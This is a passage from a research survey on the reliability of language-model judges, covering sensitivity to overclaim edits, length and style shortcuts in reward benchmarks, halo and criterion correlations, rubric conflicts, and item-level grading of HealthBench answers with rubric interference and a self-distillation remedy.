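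This step needed people because filtering the edits with a model would have removed the cases that models tend to miss. An earlier version of the procedure kept an edit only if the checking model classified the claim as broader, and in one check the model rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, its response identified the change but described it as unimportant.

### Conditions, hedges and intensifiers

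The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts, averaged over all seven.

| Edit | Kind | Sentences | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | scope | 34 | 29.9% |
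| Deleting a condition | strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | harmless | 22 | 8.4% |
| Using more formal wording | harmless | 54 | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | harmless | 20 | 2.9% |

Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges were therefore almost six times as likely to change their verdict after a relevant edit as after a harmless one, but they missed about two thirds of the relevant edits.

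Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121 with a 95 percent interval of 0.052 to 0.189. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003.

The judges noticed deleted conditions 37.9 percent of the time, about as often as the average scope edit. They noticed the other two strength edits, which involve hedges and intensifiers, only 22 percent of the time, so those two account for the gap between scope and strength edits.

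One possible reason is that deleting a condition also changes what a claim covers. Without "in this basin", a reader could easily take the claim to apply to any basin. The division into scope and strength explains 40 percent of the variation among the seven rates for relevant edits, and moving deleted conditions into the scope group would raise that to about 71 percent. But a better grouping is easy to find after seeing seven numbers, so this one would need a new test.

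Length may also partly explain why the judges appeared to detect deleted conditions. These edits changed a sentence's length by a median of 13 percent, more than any other relevant edit, and the judges gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences. A judge biased toward detail would give a lower grade to a claim that had lost its condition, even without detecting the problem. The correlations between length and grade were small (0.03 to 0.11), so length probably explains little of the result.

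Chen and colleagues also use the distinction to explain a result from Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that asking a model for accuracy can make its summaries overgeneralize more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model narrows the scope of its claims but drops hedges and conditions to sound certain. They present this as a finding in the abstract, but state in the section on it that they have not run the experiment.

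The judges differed greatly in sensitivity.

| Judge | S | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

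Llama 4 Scout ties for the best invariance, but it comes close to never changing its verdict. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results don't show how well the strongest judges would do. The study covers four domains, but the paper doesn't name them or report results for each. A judge might also detect an overclaim but lower its grade too little to cross the cutoff, so R may understate how often the judges detected overclaims.

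Larger and newer models also react unevenly to changes in meaning. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, score how similar a document was to a copy with one altered sentence. Every model lowered its score most for a negation, less for a swapped name, and least for a swap of "and" and "or". GPT-5.6 Sol still gave almost perfect similarity scores to 19-sentence documents that differed by a negation in the middle sentence. Those scores may be reasonable for overall similarity, but they would be seriously wrong if the model were asked whether the two documents support the same conclusion.

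### Whether added detail is harmless

The invariance score doesn't cover added detail. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding and elaboration among the harmless edits, but excluded both because the annotators didn't agree that they were harmless.

Part of the problem was that the writing model padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add claims that the evidence doesn't support. For 67 percent of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. Changing the prompt three times didn't fix this, but automatically rejecting a list of such phrases lowered the rate to 11 percent. Other studies that had a model pad answers without checking the result may have the same problem.

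The annotators still disagreed about explanatory phrases, such as expanding "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One thought the addition changed the claim's strength in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues suggest that added detail may be a third way to change a claim, alongside scope and strength. If so, a judge that reacts to such a phrase isn't necessarily biased.

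### Labels that surface form can predict

A judge with poor sensitivity can still do well on a benchmark if the labels are easy to predict from something else. To test for this, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better. The classifiers used length, counts of features such as punctuation and digits, and short strings of characters, but not the question.

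| Benchmark | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Guessing would get 50 percent. The paper reports 55 to 67 percent across five public sets, but only four of them contain pairs. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has a rating for each answer, and the classifiers predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

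Short strings of characters can include whole words, so some of the accuracy may come from content. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding features that predict labels, found that apologetic refusals predicted labels with perfect precision on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. A refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so using it as a cue isn't necessarily a mistake. Length and formatting, the main predictors on another part of the benchmark, are harder to defend as cues.

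Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) designed *RewardBench* so that the better answer would be of similar length or shorter, because reward models were known to favor long answers. In the released data, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7 percent of pairs. The correction for length therefore created a new bias, which gives an advantage to models that favor shorter answers.

Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in half of the pairs. If it guesses on the rest, it will score 75 percent. If it instead picks the shorter answer, and that answer is better in about 60 percent of the remaining pairs, it will score about 80 percent. The bias looks like better judgment, but on a benchmark that favored longer answers to the same degree, it would lower the score to about 70 percent.

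The real advantage may be smaller. About a third of RewardBench consists of pairs of correct and faulty code, and Lambert and colleagues note that the two versions often differ by just one or two tokens, the short units of text that models process. An exact count can identify the shorter version, but a judge that prefers concise answers might not notice the difference.

Human votes have a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that preferring the longer answer matches about 57 percent of human choices in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, another set of preferences. On MT-Bench, people agreed with one another on just over 80 percent of votes, and the classifiers come within about 13 points of that. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a flaw in the data or a real preference for longer answers.

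*RM-Bench* (2024) controls for style more directly. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), *RM-Bench* has three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine combinations. The better answer has the more elaborate style in three, the plainer style in three, and the same style in three, so preferring either elaborate or plain answers gives no advantage overall.

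This design probably helps explain why RM-Bench was the hardest to predict, but Chen and colleagues can't have used all the combinations, because their number of pairs, 3,981, isn't a multiple of nine. They may have paired only answers in the same style, which would also remove style as a cue.

If no pair in a benchmark differs by a deleted condition, a judge can ignore conditions without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues couldn't check for this because none of the public sets labels pairs by the type of difference. To measure how much existing labels inflate a judge's accuracy, they also designed a new set in which annotators would label single sentences without knowing their source. That experiment still needs a second round of annotation.

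### Remedies that reduce sensitivity

Phrases like "in this basin" and "in adults under 40" make a text longer and more specific. A judge that learned to ignore all detail would give the same verdict with or without them. It would show no bias toward detail and score perfectly on tests with irrelevant edits, but it could no longer detect when a claim goes beyond its evidence.

Chen and colleagues say they know of no previous work that measured a judge's sensitivity, but Hu and colleagues had tested judges with both harmful and harmless edits, as had *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024). The latter shows how a remedy can improve S but lower R. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score after 71 percent of harmless edits and 54 percent of factual errors. When the prompt named a criterion and included a rubric,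 those figures rose to 97 and 76 percent.

S rose from 0.71 to 0.97, while R for factual errors fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Their sum barely changed, from 1.17 to 1.21. The longer prompt mostly made the judge less likely to change its score for any reason. The rubric's three-point scale may have contributed, since widening it to five points helped slightly.

The reverse is also possible. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a reference answer, it awarded a perfect score to only 1 percent of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13 percent of the harmless rewrites. The 1 percent figure alone therefore overstates how well the model distinguished wrong answers from correct ones.

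Training against length bias has a similar drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the methods more than doubled the failure rate.

Chen and colleagues predict that using several judges, or asking one judge several times, would make verdicts more stable (raising S) but no more sensitive (leaving R unchanged), though they haven't tested this.

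Training could instead include both kinds of edit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on edits that should change its score and on pairs labelled as ties. Some of the ties match two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answer is useful and the model should learn not to prefer one for its length or style. To teach a judge when detail matters, the training data would also need pairs in which a claim loses a necessary condition, with the original labelled as better, and pairs in which a claim loses an irrelevant detail, labelled as ties.

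## Criteria that rise and fall together in chatbot and essay scores

Many data sets already contain scores on several criteria for the same texts, so researchers can look for confusion between criteria by checking whether those scores rise and fall together, as GPT-3.5's fluency and coherence scores did on SummEval. This takes less work than making controlled edits. A high correlation can mean that a judge rewards detail even when scoring other criteria, but it can also arise because good texts are often both detailed and accurate.

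### How a fair judge can produce a high correlation

Suppose an essay's grammar G and its level of detail D both depend on the writer's skill q, and each also depends on something else:

G = q + u and D = q + v

Suppose grammar is G = q + u and detail is D = q + v, where q, u and v are independent and each has a variance of 1. Grammar and detail then correlate at 0.5. A judge that measures grammar perfectly and ignores detail will give grammar scores that also correlate with detail at 0.5. A biased judge that scores grammar as G + 0.2D will produce a correlation of 0.63. Someone who sees the 0.63 can't tell how much of it comes from bias without knowing the 0.5.

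A biased judge's scores can also be uncorrelated with detail. This would happen to the same judge's grammar scores if detailed essays tended to have slightly worse grammar, with a correlation of −0.2.

Adding one unit of detail without altering the grammar changes the fair judge's score by 0 and the biased judge's by 0.2, regardless of how grammar and detail are related in the collection.

### Style, conciseness and the overall verdict

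Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people asked on Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges rate the answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

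| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues expected judges to weight the criteria equally when not told which mattered most. They conclude that judges implicitly give more weight to style and completeness. They use this preference to explain why a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, whose answers they call verbose, didactic and blandly polite, outranked a version of GPT-4.

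A preference for fuller answers would produce the high correlation with completeness and the low one with conciseness, but these correlations don't show how much weight the judge gave each criterion. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that can barely hold a conversation, to versions of GPT-4. A model that weak will lose on style, completeness and correctness, so even a judge that based its overall scores only on correctness would show high correlations for all three. A low correlation doesn't prove a low weight either. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so the correlation with safety could be low even if the judge gave safety a high weight.

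It is also unclear whether style determined the judge's verdict or the judge's overall assessment determined the style score.

### When the rubric doesn't settle the winner

Often a rubric implies no weighting of its criteria, in which case a judge's weighting can't be called an implicit reweighting. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A passes two criteria by naming two options (walking and the bus) and mentioning the cost. Response B passes two others by choosing one option and using at most 12 words. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin.

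If the rubric gives no weights, neither verdict follows from it. When a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption, Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term describes only the output, not the judge's intent.

One experiment tested whether judges decline to name a winner when the criteria conflict. Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, received an exact list of which response was better on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The prompt allowed a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All six models handled every clear case correctly, but they still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts. When the two responses were swapped, 577 of these choices stayed with the same response, which in every case had won more criteria, although the prompt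 forbade majority voting.

If detail counts toward more than one criterion in a rubric, such as completeness and depth, a majority rule gives it extra influence. A judge could then favor detailed answers even if it scored each criterion correctly.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgments across three models. But it can't supply a trade-off that nobody specified. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged actual responses under a rubric with no stated priorities, it did not state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. A reader of such a verdict can't tell whether the judge decided that completeness matters more than brevity or missed the conflict.

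### Verdicts that the criterion scores don't explain

In a follow-up on Arena-Hard, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked how much of a judge's overall verdict its own criterion scores can explain. They call this schematic adherence. For judgment i, let oᵢ be the overall verdict on a five-point scale and fᵢ₁, …, fᵢ₅ the scores on the five criteria. They fit

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

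and calculate the share of the variation in verdicts that the formula reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

Here ôᵢ is the verdict the formula predicts and ō is the average verdict. They also try a version with squares and products of the scores, and keep whichever R² is higher. The table shows what remains unexplained.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
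| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

They also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. They call this factor collapse, meaning that five supposedly distinct criteria behave almost like one.

Criterion scores explain little here, although style had correlated with the overall score at 0.999 a year earlier. Averaging can account for most of the difference, because the earlier figure compares models' scores over the whole benchmark, while schematic adherence concerns single judgments. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.3 across single judgments, so that one explains 9 percent of the variation in the other. If they share only the difference between strong and weak models, and the rest is independent from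 question to question, averaging over 500 questions raises the correlation to about 0.995. Feuer and colleagues found the same effect in Arena-Hard's final rankings, where the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variation.

Some of the unexplained variation has innocent causes. The researchers prompted the judge to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that does this will use different weights for a coding question and a poem, and a formula with fixed weights can't account for the difference. Failed outputs may also contribute, because the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a score. That happened for 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the relevant runs. Failed outputs can't be the main cause for QwQ-32B, because in one run they made up under 1 percent of its scores, yet about 60 percent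 of the variation was unexplained.

The prompt also makes the correlations between criteria harder to interpret. It forbids mixing criteria and explains that completeness is irrelevant to correctness, but its definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher. A judge that gives brief answers extra credit for correctness could be following that remark.

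### Reliability statistics and the texts being scored

The follow-up also rates the benchmark with statistics from psychological testing, including Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items (here, the questions) ranks whatever is being tested. Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that such a statistic may reflect the texts more than the judge.

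Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. He chose which claims to include, so he knew the correct verdict on each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, produced 180 usable outputs, and was wrong on 4.72 percent of the claims. Zhu then calculated KR-20, the form of alpha for yes-or-no scores, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

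In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with twice the error rate could get nearly the same value if the answers varied more in quality. Errors can raise KR-20 when the judge repeats them within the same answer.

Zhu doesn't say the Arena-Hard study made this mistake. All of its judges scored the same benchmark, so differences between the texts can't explain differences between the judges. But a higher alpha wouldn't show that a judge is more accurate.

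The comparison of schematic adherence still holds for the same reason. On these answers, GPT-4o mini's verdicts followed its own criterion scores much more closely than DeepSeek-R1-32B's did. The warning about rankings also holds, since a smooth ranking can hide a great deal of disagreement in single judgments. The claim that such rankings are "largely noise" is harder to defend, because variation that a fixed formula can't explain need not be random. Repeating the same judgments would show how much of it is random.

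Factor collapse is also uncertain. Zhu recommends calculating every such statistic on error-free scores as well. If error-free scores for correctness and completeness also correlated at 0.93 across these models, the judges would not have collapsed the two criteria. Arena-Hard has no error-free scores with which to check this. This comparison, too, included OPT-125M.

### Halo in essay scores

Human raters provide another baseline. Researchers have studied halo in people for a century, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981). *LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, tests whether language models show more halo than people do. He pre-registered the study in 2026, fixing his hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

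Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays written for practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each essay gets separate marks for five competencies. The judges' raw marks for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but much of that reflects real differences between students. Sunkavalli therefore measured residual halo, which is the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for how good the essay is, how severe the judge is and how hard the competency is. For each mark, the standardized residual is

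z = (actual mark − expected mark) / standard deviation

A judge's residual halo is the correlation between its residuals for two different competencies, averaged over all ten pairs. A positive halo means that an essay the judge scores higher than expected for one competency, such as grammar, also tends to score higher than expected for others, such as argument.

The mean over the twelve judges was 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest value, 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, 0.49. Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the value for the cheaper judges.

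The planned comparison used trained raters of English essays from ASAP, an older essay-scoring competition. Their residual halo was close to zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, with an overall baseline of 0.148. The judges' residual halo exceeded this baseline by slightly more than the 0.10 the plan required, but the judges had scored different essays, in another language, on different criteria.

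Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the same traits in the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, and analyzed both groups' scores together.

| Residual halo | ASAP set 7 | ASAP set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. This reverses the planned result, but it doesn't show that judges have less halo than people. Adding the judges to the analysis was enough to raise the human raters' figures from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, probably because the estimate of each essay's quality now came from eleven judges and two people together. If a person thought more highly of an essay than the judges did, all of that person's marks for it would be higher than expected, which looks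 like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that he might not have run the second check if the first comparison had failed.

Residual halo measures how one judge departs from the group, so it can miss a preference for detail that the whole group shares. If every judge gave detailed essays higher marks on every competency, the statistical model would treat those essays as better and subtract the effect.

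People's own scores are hard to interpret as well. Pan and colleagues analyzed MultiPref, a set of human comparisons with scores on several criteria. When a rater's criterion scores didn't favor opposite answers, the answer they favored contradicted the rater's overall choice only 0.6 percent of the time. When Pan and colleagues replaced the rater's scores with the average of other people's, this rose to 28.8 percent. People may see the answers differently, or they may adjust their criterion scores to fit a choice they have already made. The second explanation would be halo, but the correlations are the same in both cases.

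### Detail among 87 attributes

A judge can notice that one response is more detailed than another without giving the difference much weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and weighting separately. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity, humor and factual accuracy, and say which response had more of each. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted a judge's answer only if it stayed the same. They call these answers the judge's perception.

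Prioritization is how much each attribute contributes to the judge's overall choice. They estimated it with a regression:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dₖ is +1 if the judge found more of attribute k in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. An attribute's importance is its absolute weight divided by the judge's average absolute weight, so an importance of 1 is average.

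Judges often agreed about the attributes and still chose different winners. In one pair of answers about working out at home, all 19 judges in the main analysis found the same answer more specific, but 8 preferred the other overall. Among judges that disagreed about the winner, 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons matched. That agreement depends on discarding the judges' unstable answers. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners.

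The table gives results for all 21 judges. The last column shows how often two judges agreed about the attribute when they preferred different responses.

| Attribute | Importance | Agreement about the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Completeness | 1.29 | 81.9% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 76.6% |
| Informativeness | 1.00 | 87.4% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Detail level | 0.65 | 92.5% |
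| Specificity | 0.59 | 89.7% |
| Depth | 0.27 | 89.6% |

Judges agree well about which response is more detailed, and detail level has below-average importance. Detail may matter more to them than that suggests, because the list of attributes contains many near-synonyms. The weight for detail level describes only its contribution when completeness, informativeness, depth and the other attributes stay the same. This kind of regression also penalizes large weights, so it tends to split the credit between attributes that overlap. If ten attributes were exact copies of one another, each would get a tenth of their joint weight, and all ten could look unimportant. Importance also doesn't depend on the sign of the weight, so it doesn't show whether detail helped or hurt.

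Fitting the weights on separate halves of the data gave similar results for each judge, so the weights reflect something stable. But Cao and colleagues caution that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not how it works internally.

Correlations with the correct labels depend heavily on how the data set was built. Picking the more verbose response matches 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, an AI-labelled collection, but only 27 percent in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K. The data also include pairs from RM-Bench, and in each the better answer is plain and the worse one is elaborate and formatted. When the researchers refitted the weights to match the labels on these pairs, average accuracy rose from 65 to 94 percent. The new weights probably counted elaborateness against an answer, which works for these pairs only because of how the researchers selected them.

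### Editing the answers instead

The 2024 Arena-Hard study shows how much the effect of an edit can differ from what a correlation suggests. Feuer and colleagues took their top-scoring model's answers, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For the false version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o mini made the other changes, with instructions not to alter or remove any factual claims.

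| Change to the answers | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Compressing the answers lowered scores almost five times as much as making them wrong, although the correlations suggested that conciseness would hardly matter and correctness would matter a lot. Style had the highest correlation, but that single figure hides very different effects, since bland wording lowered scores the least and sarcasm lowered them the most.

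The edits aren't comparable in size, since one false fact is a small change to a long answer and maximum compression is a drastic one. The compressed answers may also have lost some content despite the instructions. Even if they kept every claim, a judge could fairly mark down their telegraphic prose, because the rubric specifies a friendly, conversational tone.

These losses are also in the overall score, where such trade-offs are legitimate. To measure invariance and sensitivity, as Chen and colleagues did, an experimenter would have the judge score only correctness, both after shortening the text without removing any claims and after making a fact false.

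## Medical answers graded item by item

The usual advice for keeping a judge's criteria separate is to ask about one criterion at a time. Many evaluators go further and replace a broad criterion, such as accuracy, with a list of short items that an answer either meets or doesn't. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, clinicians wrote separate items for each of 5,000 conversations about health.

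*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a patient whose blood pressure is still 145/95 on an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug. To meet the item, an answer must name a standard class of second-line drug and a correct starting dose. The model suggests adding a low-dose thiazide diuretic, such as 12.5 mg of hydrochlorothiazide. The judge reads the conversation, the answer and the item, finds both the class and the dose, and returns a pass.

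If an item requires a specific drug and dose, an answer that only suggests "a second drug" should fail, and so should one with a wrong dose, however precise. Other items describe faults, and an answer "meets" such an item only if it has the fault. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes the example "is overly verbose" in its grading prompt. Each item carries positive or negative points, so a fuller answer can fairly earn a higher total. A bias toward detail would show up in the verdicts on individual items, for instance if a judge passed an answer on the dose item because it was full of facts about diet.

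### Reversing the item

Bagaria and colleagues tested how well a judge follows the item it is given. They used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with one set of answers from Gemma 7B and another from Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B rewrote each item to reverse its meaning. The researchers checked the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, then judged each answer on the original item and on the reversed one.

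If the two items are exact opposites, every verdict should reverse. Few did.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed items | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Nearly all the failures are in the last row. Across both versions of the items, the judge returned "met" only 9 percent of the time for Gemma's answers and 19 percent for Llama's. If it had judged the two versions as exact opposites, the rate would have been 50 percent.

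Some of these rejections may be right, because an answer with no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor its possible reverse, "gives a wrong dose". A vague answer would fail both versions of many such items, so the reversal rates don't measure the judge's accuracy. Keeping only pairs in which the answer clearly met exactly one of the two items would have avoided this problem.

The judge may also have applied "met" as if it meant that the answer contains something, which would be wrong for items that require something to be absent. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a possible sign of this when they gave Jev, a typed decision model, a fixed instruction that defined "met" by what is present in the answer. On HealthBench, the largest loss of accuracy, 30.8 points, was on an item that requires the answer to contain no harmful inaccuracies. That figure is based on at most 13 answers.

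Bagaria and colleagues also kept the item fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 items, Mistral 7B wrote one answer that should meet it and one that shouldn't. The judge got both right in 37.7 percent of cases and both wrong in 17.8 percent. It accepted 59 percent of the answers meant to pass and 40 percent of those meant to fail, so the answer's content made only a small difference. Some of the apparent errors may have arisen because Mistral wrote answers that didn't meet or miss the item as intended.

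A third test is less informative. A classifier that saw the items but none of the answers predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of about 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the items, because most answers fail a demanding item.

The two tests that changed the item or the answer gave the judge only one item at a time, which is the usual remedy. This remedy can't help a judge whose verdicts depend so little on what the item means.

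Newer judges are more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three of them with physicians on 406 answer-item pairs from HealthBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the physicians' majority verdict 79.6 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.4 percent. Always choosing "met" would match it 53.7 percent of the time. Where at least three physicians had judged an item, a single physician matched the others 87.3 percent of the time, though there were only 50 such cases.

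Luna also leaned toward "not met". It rejected 40 percent of the items that physicians considered met and accepted 17 percent of those they considered unmet. Gemini's errors were balanced. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't reverse any items, so their results don't show how these judges would grade reversed items.

### Verdicts that depend on the other items

HealthBench answers in the self-distillation study have an average of 11.5 rubric items each, so grading 500 answers one item at a time takes about 5,750 calls. Showing the judge all of an answer's items at once reduces this to 500 calls, but leads to what the researchers call rubric interference, in which the verdict on one item changes depending on which other items are shown.

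Let R and R′ be two lists that both contain item c, and let J(x, c | R) be the verdict on answer x for that item when the judge sees list R. A judge free of interference has

J(x, c | R) = J(x, c | R′)

Unlike in a test of criterion independence, the text stays the same and only the list changes.

On HealthBench, grading items in lists of up to ten instead of one at a time changed 11.3 percent of verdicts with Qwen3-32B as the judge and 26.7 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating an identical request changed at most 2 percent, so random variation explains little of these changes.

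The paper emphasizes a more striking figure, that Qwen3-32B gave fully consistent verdicts on only 36 percent of answers. But an answer fails this measure if even one verdict changes. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11.3 percent chance of changing, only about 30 percent of answers would be fully consistent.

Interference grew with the length of the list. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with items scored from 0 to 4, the average change in Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the items or adding items from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts. These changed verdicts are the clearest errors, because neither alteration adds information about the answer.

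In the paper's worked example, an answer's scores move apart when criteria are graded together, whereas a halo effect would pull them closer. Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when given each criterion separately. When given both along with readability, it raised comprehension to 4 and lowered factual support to 2. One example can't show which pattern is more common, but interference between criteria evidently isn't always a halo effect.

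A changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on 77.3 percent of HealthBench items when given the whole list, and on 72.9 percent when given each item alone. Llama 3.1 8B also agreed with GPT-4.1 more often with the list, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more often without it. GPT-4.1 is another language model and can be wrong, but these results are a reason not to treat the isolated verdict as the correct one. Related items may sometimes help a judge identify an item's purpose.

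### Training a judge to ignore the rest of the list

The proposed remedy keeps the single call and trains the judge to write about each item as if it had seen no others. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities for each token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student. The training has four steps:

1. The student judges an answer against the whole list, writing an analysis and a verdict for each item. The training program shuffles the list and sometimes adds items from unrelated conversations.
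2. The program separates the analyses from the rest of the text, which consists mainly of verdicts and formatting.
3. The teacher reads each analysis with only the matching item in view, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities, computed with the whole list in view, toward the teacher's.

The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from text that it has just written. After each step, the teacher's parameters φ move slightly toward the student's parameters θ:

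φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ

This keeps the teacher stable while the student changes. Training minimizes

L = L₁ + 0.4 · L₂

where L₁ is the average difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities over the analyses, and L₂ is a similar average over the verdicts and formatting. For L₂, the teacher sees the whole list too. Training therefore doesn't push the verdicts directly toward the isolated ones. They should change because the analysis that leads up to them changes.

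The method needs no human labels. The table shows results before and after training, in percent. "Consistent" means the judge gave an item the same verdict with the whole list as with the item alone.

| Judge | HealthBench: items consistent | HealthBench: answers fully consistent | ResearchQA: items consistent | HealthBench: list verdicts matching GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 22 → 34 | 77.4 → 91.4 | 77.3 → 73.1 |
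| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 34 → 38 | 76.8 → 90.0 | 79.5 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 36 → 36 | 72.0 → 88.0 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 8 → 18 | 71.1 → 85.3 | 72.6 → 75.5 |

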